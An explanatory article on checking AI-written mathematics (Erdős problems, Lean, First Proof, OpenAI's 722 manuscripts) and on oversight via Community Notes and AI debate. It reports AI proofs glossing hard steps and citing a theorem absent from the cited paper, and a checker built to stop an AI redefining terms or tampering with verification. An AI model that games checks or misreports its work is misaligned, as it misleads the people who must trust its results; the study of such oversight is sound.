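At Christmas 2025 Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematical research agent, had found this solution earlier in December, but the company had not yet published its results. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

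Problem 397 took longer to trace. It asks whether there are only finitely many equations in which a product of numbers of the form C(2*m*, *m*) equals a product of different numbers of that form. The answer is no. One such equation is

C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49) = C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50),

and a simple formula gives infinitely many more. A reader can check this one with a pocket calculator. C(100, 50) is 99/25 times C(98, 49), so it is enough to confirm that 6 × 924 = 20 × 70 × 99/25. Both sides are 5,544.

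Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same one independently. Somebody noticed only afterwards that the problem was a variant of a question from the 2012 test for choosing China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. A literature search can easily miss an old competition paper. It can also miss a remark in an article on another subject. For example, Feng and colleagues found that a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089 in passing, apparently without its authors realising.

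Checking an AI solution involves asking whether the proof is valid, whether it answers the intended question, and whether it is new. The first proof of Problem 728 was valid but settled only one reading of the question. The answer to Problem 397 was valid and addressed the intended question, but was not new.

### Why a formal proof can still answer the wrong question

Lean determines whether a proof is valid. Its checking program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from axioms, definitions or results it has already accepted. A proof with a gap therefore fails, even if the explanation around it is fluent.

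*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, stresses that a proof assistant's kernel approves only the exact formal statement it checks, so somebody still has to check that this statement matches the original problem.

Such checks often turn up mistakes. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, including many Erdős problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors have fixed 291 cases in which the formal statement did not match the intended one. That count includes only the mismatches that somebody noticed, in a collection that now has 7,559 statements.

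Some mismatches come from mistakes in translation. Others come from conditions that mathematicians leave unstated, or from errors in the original source. Problem 978 had missing conditions. For a polynomial *f* of degree *k* that does not factor, it asked whether infinitely many values *f*(*n*) are free of (*k* − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime to that power divides them. Take

*f*(*n*) = *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)(*n* + 4) + 8.

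Here *k* is 5, so the question is about cubes. Every value of *f* is a product of five consecutive whole numbers, which is always a multiple of 120 and therefore of 2³, so the answer for this polynomial is trivially no. After several attempts to write the problem in Lean, contributors added conditions that exclude such cases.

AI provers are useful for finding these mistakes. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the collection. People who inspect its successes find that most reveal a faulty statement rather than a mathematical discovery, so an unexpectedly easy proof is a reason to recheck the statement.

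An AI can also compare the statements directly. In *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one agent compares each formal target with the ordinary statement before other agents start proving the target, because a "valid but wrong theorem" can waste hours of computing. But this agent reads mathematical prose much as any other language model does, so its verdict is less certain than the kernel's, and it may miss the same errors as the translator.

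Published scores also depend on whether the formal statements match the original problems. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with Lean proofs, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Lean had accepted all nine proofs, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine statements belonged to only seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved. A fifth depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The agent had disproved one reading and proved another, while a third remains open. For the remaining two problems, it had settled only some parts or a variant.

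Novelty is outside Lean's reach altogether, because the kernel checks a rediscovered proof in the same way as a new one.

### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

Feng and colleagues measured, on a larger scale, what these checks involve. From 2 to 9 December 2025 they ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical language, and an AI verifier within the system screened them before anyone read them.

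| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI screening | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of 200 graded answers that passed the AI screening, 63 were valid (a precision of 31.5%), and only 13 solved the intended problem (6.5%). The screening's recall is unknown because nobody graded the answers it rejected.

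Only 13 of the 63 valid proofs (21%) answered the intended question, which shows how much statement fidelity matters. Many of the other 50 were trivial. Lean would have accepted all 63 if they had been formal proofs of the statements as Aletheia read them. Some of the mismatches were avoidable, because the researchers had not given Aletheia the site's conventions for ambiguous terms. In other cases, the site had miscopied the problem or Erdős had misstated it. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial version of Problem 75, but outside experts then found that Erdős's own wording in the paper was flawed.

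Even validity was not always clear. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer to Problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth rejected it because a key step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving the details. The graders debated the point but did not agree, and the researchers used an answer from a different run in the paper. A formal proof would have had to include the missing steps.

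Of the 13 useful answers, five identified a published solution, and four were correct arguments that turned out to match earlier results. The other four seemed new, but two solved only part of a problem. Formal proof aside, the experts thought none of the four was worth a paper by itself, although the solution to Problem 1051 later grew into one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an overview from November, still gives the number of new solutions as four.

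Grading took a lot of expert time. Most of the team did not specialise in the relevant areas, so they first cut the 212 answers to 27 quickly, which sacrificed some accuracy. Specialists then read those carefully and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a result was new. The longest and hardest part was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine as the team searched the literature, and the number of useful results fell again after the team showed the solutions to outside experts and then published them. People graded 50 answers for every new result.

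The 1.9% figure (13 out of 700) is not the rate at which Aletheia solves open problems, because nine of the 13 problems already had solutions. It partly measures how out of date the list was. Counting only the new results gives 4 out of at most 691, but that denominator still includes faulty statements and probably other problems solved long ago. The numerator may also be too low, because the screening could have rejected correct answers.

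Aletheia's score also depends on how many obscure problems are on the list. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems it resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult, so it would score lower on a list of famous problems.

### Letting a program accept the proofs

Models have improved a great deal since that study and now produce more proofs. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine leading mathematicians assessed the proof in a companion paper. Less famous results rarely get such attention. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked, and that "no human is going to read" them. OpenAI has since released 722 AI-written manuscripts at once, about half of them unverified at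 the time.

The work of checking proofs is probably heaviest in Erdős's fields. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* found that the share of new mathematics papers disclosing a substantive contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% in August, and that combinatorics had the most such papers. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős community to concentrate on his own work. Van Doorn remains enthusiastic, and simplifies and generalises AI proofs until others can follow them. This is slow work for anyone with a day job.

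In FrontierMath Erdős, a test that Adamczewski and Bloom published in September 2026, people don't decide whether to accept a proof. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems then open on his site, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. These problems became 68 separate conjectures written in Lean, and an AI must prove or disprove each one exactly as stated. Fifty came from Formal Conjectures, and when a problem had several versions there, Bloom picked the most representative. An AI pipeline translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked each translation.

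A program called Comparator then decides whether a submission counts. It compares the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, with the trusted copy, so an AI cannot make a problem easy by redefining a term. It rejects any proof that assumes what it should prove. Finally, it runs the proof through Lean's kernel again, in case the AI tampered with the first check.

People thus check what a problem means before anyone tries to solve it, once per problem instead of once per answer. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Nobody had to read the failures among these 340 attempts. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures within the limits, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. One of the five was Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős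 called perhaps his first serious problem. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, most of it spent on proofs that did not succeed.

Comparator's precision should be close to 100% for the formal statements. Its recall is lower, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on published results that nobody has formalised. Comparator also can't check solutions to problems that nobody knows how to state in Lean, and it gives no credit for partial progress. First Proof, a project in which expert referees read AI proofs of unpublished results, can accept a good proof with minor flaws, but it has to find referees for every batch.

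Bloom believed the problems were open before Astra attempted them, so part of the novelty question was settled in advance, as far as a search can settle it. This does not show how much of a proof is new, since a solution may combine known ideas. Astra disproved Problem 74 six times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments. They expect to need time to form a proper opinion. Bloom has written informal accounts of all five solutions, which he regards as placeholders until experts in each field have worked through the proofs and written full papers.

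## First Proof and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: expert review at two scales

A program can check a proof written in Lean, but many AI proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, so people have to check them. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians refereed 39 AI-written solutions for First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics. Four months later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in one day.

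### Ten lemmas and no referees

First Proof began in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten questions from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Most were lemmas from larger works. The mathematicians had a proof for each question, roughly five pages or shorter, and kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February. AI systems therefore could not find the answers online, but everybody knew that the answers existed.

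Anyone could take part, but the organisers did not grade the solutions or verify how much human help each system had. Participants discussed the solutions informally in an online forum, and experts also assessed the companies' solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. Another of OpenAI's solutions looked correct at first, but experts later changed their minds, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*.

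### Thirty referees in two days

For the next ten problems, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, made the procedure much stricter.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Anyone | Four systems built on publicly available models |
| Who ran the systems | The participants | First Proof |
| Human help | Nobody verified whether there was any | Almost certainly none |
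| Length of the human proof | Up to 5 pages | Up to 8 pages |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees per solution |

The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They saw each solution under an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so they did not know which system had written it. A solution passed if they rated it essentially flawless or asked for only minor revisions, and failed if they asked for major revisions or rejected it. They could not rate a correct solution lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or references.

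Some referees were unsure how to tell minor errors from major ones. The editors told them to call an error minor if they would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. A solution with a major error would need to be checked again after the repair.

| System | Solutions | Passed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
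| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 10 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | $1,014 |
| All | 39 | 17 | $9,116 |

The university systems are programs that call commercial models many times. First Proof passed 17 of the 39 solutions, including five it judged essentially flawless. It asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil's tenth solution is missing because of a technical fault, and the organisers think it would plausibly have passed. This is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best model with six or seven solutions.

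A solution could pass without fully answering the question. One problem was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality always holds. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the inequality only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The passing solution proved it for other values, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and gave counterexamples for most values above 1/3.

### How often the referees disagreed

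The editors' summaries clearly describe referees disagreeing over the ratings of two of the 39 solutions. In one case, a referee wanted minor revisions and another thought the solution essentially flawless. In the other, the referees debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. Neither disagreement affected whether the solution passed.

Two is a minimum, because some summaries give the editors' decision without each referee's rating. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues later used the batch to test AI proof checkers in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026). They excluded one system and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. They may have dropped some for other reasons, but disagreement was probably more common than the summaries show.

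First Proof's referees also had unusually good conditions for agreeing. They were in the same building, could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, and could compare the AI solutions with a human one that an expert had already refereed.

### What the referee reports show

The AI systems often proved routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". A reader who checks a few random steps of a faulty proof would therefore tend to see sound ones.

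Some errors were easy to find. One Momus solution contained two false inequalities about the sizes of four-dimensional boxes. A referee noticed that doubling every length would multiply one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so no such inequality can hold at every size. Anyone who knows how volumes scale could make this check.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the same problem relied on a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was practically the statement the system had to prove, and Guth's paper does not contain it. All three referees noticed. A non-specialist could have looked up the paper, but would have needed to understand it well enough to be sure the theorem was not there in different words.

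Checking the same system's solution to a problem about a randomly evolving process required expertise. The task was to decide whether the process can have more than one equilibrium, a distribution of states that stays the same over time. ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it applied to every starting point, when it applies only to "almost every" one. The exceptions matter because a second equilibrium could be concentrated entirely on them. ChatGPT presented the solution as complete, and the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

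Deciding whether a gap is repairable can take longer than finding it. One step in a ProofCouncil solution relied on a "fact" that is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it, but concluded that a proof would take substantial work. Another solution had a sound approach, but a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the write-up.

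Referees found missing or incorrect references in more than half of the solutions, including many that passed. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz. Two of them did not cite him at all, though both reused his labels B, T, D and H. First Proof passed all three solutions because the mathematics was right, although the editors said a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately.

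Expert readers are useful even when a proof is correct, because they can see strengths that an automatic check of correctness would miss. In one of the best solutions, ProofCouncil solved the equilibrium problem with a new method that gave a slightly stronger intermediate result than the human proof, and the referees recognised this.

### Making wrong answers cost something

The 19 rejected solutions probably took about half of the referees' time. Five included a notice that the proof was incomplete. According to Jiang and colleagues, a wrong solution could score below zero in the third batch, whose results appeared in October 2026. The score therefore reflects the burden of reading a wrong solution.

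Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and no submission scores 0. If a system has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for submitting is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is positive only if the solution is more likely to be right than wrong. A system that can estimate its own reliability then has a reason to withhold proofs that are probably wrong. Stack Overflow's users had no such reason when they could post ChatGPT's answers without penalty.

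Expert grading is still hard to repeat. Adamczewski and Bloom object that the verdicts are subjective and that referees have to start again for every new system. Researchers can avoid this by letting a model grade the proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) credits a system called Ansatz with passes on all ten second-batch problems. A model accepted nine as complete, and the tenth was a partial result. These passes are not equivalent to those from First Proof's referees, because a model did the grading and the human solutions had already been public for about four months.

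### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on GitHub. The manuscripts name no human authors and fall into 372 families of related results. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). This figure is useful because companies often announce successes without disclosing how many problems they tried. But 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate, because about half of the manuscripts were unverified. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

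The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the company repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and replaced an outdated citation.

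OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a public history file alongside the manuscripts and attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper. Readers can therefore learn from the mistakes, which they usually can't do with a deleted Stack Overflow answer. The speed of the withdrawals doesn't show whether outside readers or OpenAI found the errors.

The 17 changes affected 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that is an error rate only if specialists had carefully read all 722 by then. If they had read only 50, about a third of those needed correction. GitHub does not publish who has read a file, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer. More errors have turned up since, including mistakes that an AI reviewer found in 11 of the preprints.

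### Which manuscripts get read?

Famous results have an obvious advantage in getting checked. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomial maps, which he had found with Claude. The counterexample was also easy to check because it is an explicit formula. A reader has to confirm that a certain determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which is routine algebra with a computer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that someone verified it within a day in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and that Terence Tao published an explanation.

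Many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts probably have neither advantage. A manuscript on an obscure question may have only a few qualified readers, and they may not know that it exists. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* picks out two of the claimed results, one about sets in four-dimensional space that contain a line segment in every direction and the other a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. One of the withdrawn manuscripts also dealt with a special case of a famous problem, the Hodge conjecture. This fits the idea that readers start with the famous problems, but a single withdrawal is very little evidence.

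OpenAI also needed the goodwill of people it had not asked beforehand, whereas First Proof invited its referees and gave them modest research funding. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians, said after OpenAI's release that mathematicians had not requested this work, and it described the publication of more than 700 documents at once as a display of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, and Tao shared the statement. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomed scrutiny and would correct errors or withdraw papers it could not repair. If many specialists join the boycott, though, fewer qualified readers will be left to find those errors.

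### How long would it take to read them all?

If all 30 First Proof referees worked eight hours on each of the two days, they spent 480 hours on 39 solutions, or about 12 hours per solution. Each solution had two or three referees, so a single report would have taken roughly four to six hours.

Refereeing the solutions cost far more than producing them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions cost about $12 each to produce. If an expert's time is worth $50 an hour, refereeing one of them cost about $600, or 50 times as much.

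The time needed for OpenAI's manuscripts depends on how many of them people read, how long they are and how many readers each one gets:

| Assumptions | Expert hours | Compared with First Proof |
|---|---|---|
| One reader spends 5 hours on each of the 722 manuscripts | 3,600 | 7.5 times |
| The unverified half gets a First Proof-style review | 4,400 | 9 times |
| All 722 get a First Proof-style review | 8,900 | 18.5 times |
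| All 722 average 30 pages, and two readers each spend half an hour per page | 21,700 | 45 times |

The third estimate amounts to about five years of full-time work for one person, or a two-day meeting of 555 referees. First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find 30 referees.

The total would be lower if one reader checked several related manuscripts together, since they share arguments, or if a formal proof left only the statement to check. But First Proof's conditions saved its referees time that readers of OpenAI's manuscripts would have to spend. The referees read up to four solutions to the same problem, had a correct proof to compare them with, and knew that nobody had published an answer. Readers of OpenAI's manuscripts often also have to find out whether a result is new, which was the slowest part of Google DeepMind's Erdős study. A thorough review would therefore probably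 take more than 8,900 hours.

Mathematicians could find 8,900 hours for something they considered important, since that is about nine hours each for 1,000 people. But each manuscript needs particular reviewers, and OpenAI's model could produce another batch before those reviewers finished. Chen reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

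### Rules that put the work back on authors

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to make authors do more before review begins. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names, and must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

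The limit makes authors choose their best papers. Public names put their reputations at risk, as on MathOverflow. The required video makes at least one author learn the argument well enough to present it, which should restore some of the checking that authors skip when an AI writes the proof.

All three have drawbacks. Public names make anonymous reviewing impossible, and reviewers may trust a famous author too easily. Anyone can compare the lists of submissions and accepted papers to see whose work the committee rejected, which may deter younger researchers. A limit per person can hurt students whose supervisor has already reached it. An author can rehearse an AI-written script, and even an author who understands an argument can miss a sign error in it.

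The limit also applies to each author, not to the conference as a whole. By November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800. Unless the committee's capacity has also doubled, each paper will get about half as much of the committee's time.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on punishment. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, a member of its moderation team, announced that anyone who submits inappropriate AI-produced content will be banned for one year. After the ban, arXiv will host that person's papers only if they have already passed peer review. Ars Technica (2026) had not yet received confirmation from arXiv's leadership when it reported the announcement.

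This rule makes authors responsible for faults such as invented references and leftover chatbot replies, which moderators can recognise without understanding the mathematics. It might well have caught the theorem that ChatGPT attributed to Guth, but probably not the confusion between "every" and "almost every" starting point, because the text looked like normal mathematics and honest authors make similar mistakes.

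Severe penalties also require careful judgement, because a researcher could lose a year of access over one reference that a co-author failed to check. The permanent requirement for peer review moves part of the work from arXiv's moderators to already overloaded journals.

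## Community Notes and debate experiments: checkers who know less than the author

Specialists would need thousands of hours to read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts properly, and they already have too much to referee. Far more people could help if checking did not require a specialist's knowledge. But they would need more than willingness, since even the 12 programmers who rated ChatGPT's answers failed to recognise 39% of the wrong ones. A better process might make up for some of what the checkers don't know.

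Community Notes, on the social network X, lets ordinary users write and rate corrections to posts, and discounts approval that comes from only one political side. In debate experiments, AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do.

### How X chooses which notes to show

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading can propose a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply averaged these ratings, the political side with more raters would usually win. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the system under its original name, sets out a model that avoids this. It predicts each rating as

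*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

The constant *μ* reflects how favourably people rate notes in general, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's own term, *i*ₙ, is the remaining approval. X shows the note to everyone if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

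The Community Notes model estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these estimates closely match political ideology in practice.

Suppose *μ* is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and 80 raters have viewpoint +1 while 20 have viewpoint −1. All 80 rate a note about a tax cut as helpful, and all 20 rate it as not helpful. The model then has to satisfy

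0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0,

which gives *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0.2. X does not show the note, although 80% of raters approved of it. Now suppose three quarters of each side rate a note about a doctored photo as helpful, and the rest rate it as not helpful. The average rating is 0.75 on both sides, so *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.45. X shows this note with only 75% approval.

The real calculation also pulls every term towards zero. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives a penalty of 0.15 for the rater and note terms but only 0.03 for the viewpoint terms, so the model attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can. The term for a note with few ratings also stays close to zero, however good those ratings are, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

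### Accuracy, deletions and delays

The notes have been very accurate on at least one technical subject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. That figure doesn't account for false posts that never got a note. On vaccines, a rater can also often open the linked page and compare it with the note.

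Public notes also change what authors do. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study of 264,600 posts that compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 cutoff with posts whose notes scored just below it. The two groups should be much alike, except that the public sees only the notes above the cutoff. Authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public.

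Huaxia Rui, one of the researchers, thinks authors worry about their reputations, a concern that also encourages care on MathOverflow. But a deletion is weak evidence that the note was right, because an author may delete a true post to avoid embarrassment. People who saw the post before the author deleted it may never see the correction.

Notes often arrive late. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticism of slow notes led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025. AI can write a note in minutes, but it first needs a signal that someone doubts the post. In June 2026, the smallest feed sent AI writers the posts with the most requests for a note, and the median age of those posts on arrival was about ten hours. The median was about three hours for a much larger feed that also counts weaker signs of doubt,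 such as users asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. After AI writes a note, people still have to rate it.

### Notes written by AI

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. It labels these notes as AI-generated, and people still do the rating. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that their own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Only AI had proposed notes on 42% of the posts with a public note, and only people had on another 30%.

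Bad notes reduce the number of notes an AI writer may submit each day. The limit depends on the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A writer with a score of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. The SpaceXAI writer also checks new ratings every minute and withdraws notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, but the writer could withdraw a correct note on a difficult subject because the first few raters misunderstood it.

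Li and Bakker, MIT researchers who have also published with X's Community Notes team, tested their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI notes more favourably on average. Among centrists, the advantage was about 10 percentage points.

X nevertheless showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. When a post had both kinds of note, the human note usually came first, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18).

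All these results measure whether raters found a note helpful, not whether it was true. The difference matters more as AI writers improve, because SpaceXAI trains one of its models on what raters have liked. Such training can make notes clearer and better sourced, but it also rewards any mistake that raters tend to like.

### Why agreement across politics does not settle a technical point

Suppose a post warns that attackers can guess a messaging app's encryption keys, and a note replies that the keys are safe because the app's random number generator passes the standard statistical tests. This argument is bad because a generator can pass those tests and still be predictable to anyone who works out its starting value.

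Ten people on each political side rate the note. On each side, nine rate it helpful because they find it clear and well sourced, and the tenth, a cryptographer, rates it not helpful. The average rating is 0.9 on both sides, so with *μ* at 0.3 as before, *f*ₙ is 0 and *i*ₙ is 0.6, and X shows the note.

The model has correctly detected no political slant in the note. But once it has accounted for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence (Goyal, Arora and Goel, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, 2026), so the two cryptographers' ratings count no more than anyone else's. X also limits viewpoints to a single dimension to avoid overfitting, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). If that dimension is politics, the model has no second one to separate cryptographers from other raters.

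Agreement between political opponents is useful evidence when political bias is the likely source of error. The 18 approving raters made a mistake unrelated to politics, so their political differences did not make their judgements independent. They share a blind spot, like the colleagues in Lagos who never saw the clocks change. A thousand more raters with the same blind spot would make the score more stable but would not make the note more likely to be true.

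Raters can do better when a source they trust settles the question. Li and Bakker found in their test that the AI notes had an especially clear advantage on posts about health and conspiracy theories, but little or none on posts about AI-generated content. They suggest that the AI writer does best where authoritative sources exist.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Community Notes combines the opinions that raters already have, while debate tries to give a judge better grounds for an opinion. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

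The best-known early result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, before judges who had not read the story. After three rounds, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Debate raised AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%.

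Software checked each quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse with the arguments alone than with both arguments and quotations, and better with the quotations alone. The debaters' arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story.

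Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and science. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, although a judge who could read the article needed no debate. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Much of debate's early success may therefore have come from giving judges access to a text. An AI-written proof is a harder case, because a non-expert can have the whole proof and still not understand it.

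### Debates about facts

More recent experiments have used claims that people may already have wrong beliefs about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, to judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as "mirror life", and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides.

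These studies and Khan's also tested a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the help. (In Khan's rows, the "before" figure comes from separate judgements made without any help.)

| Judges and task | One AI adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, story questions (Khan and colleagues) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
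| GPT-4-Turbo, story questions (Khan and colleagues) | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| People, little-known science (Carro and colleagues) | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, little-known science (Carro and colleagues) | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |
| GPT-5.2, little-known science (Carro and colleagues) | Not tested | 85% → 90% |

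In 140 of the COVID-19 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of these sessions. People may resist wrong advice better if the AI helps them compare the options. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content, sometimes with faulty AI assistance. Some people had a conventional AI explanation. Others had "evaluative" assistance, which usually presents evidence for and against the options instead of a recommendation. When the AI was wrong, people with evaluative assistance had about ten times the odds of choosing correctly as people with the conventional explanation.

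The gain from debate in Carro's study looks larger than it is. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject, which helps explain why their score before the debate was below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages work out to 53 of 92 judges being right after the debate, which could easily happen by guessing. Reading the debate corrected some mistakes but did not make these judges reliable.

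Combining several people's verdicts worked somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues had groups vote after reading a debate and gave confident members' votes more weight, the groups were right 65% of the time. Having people discuss the debate instead did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

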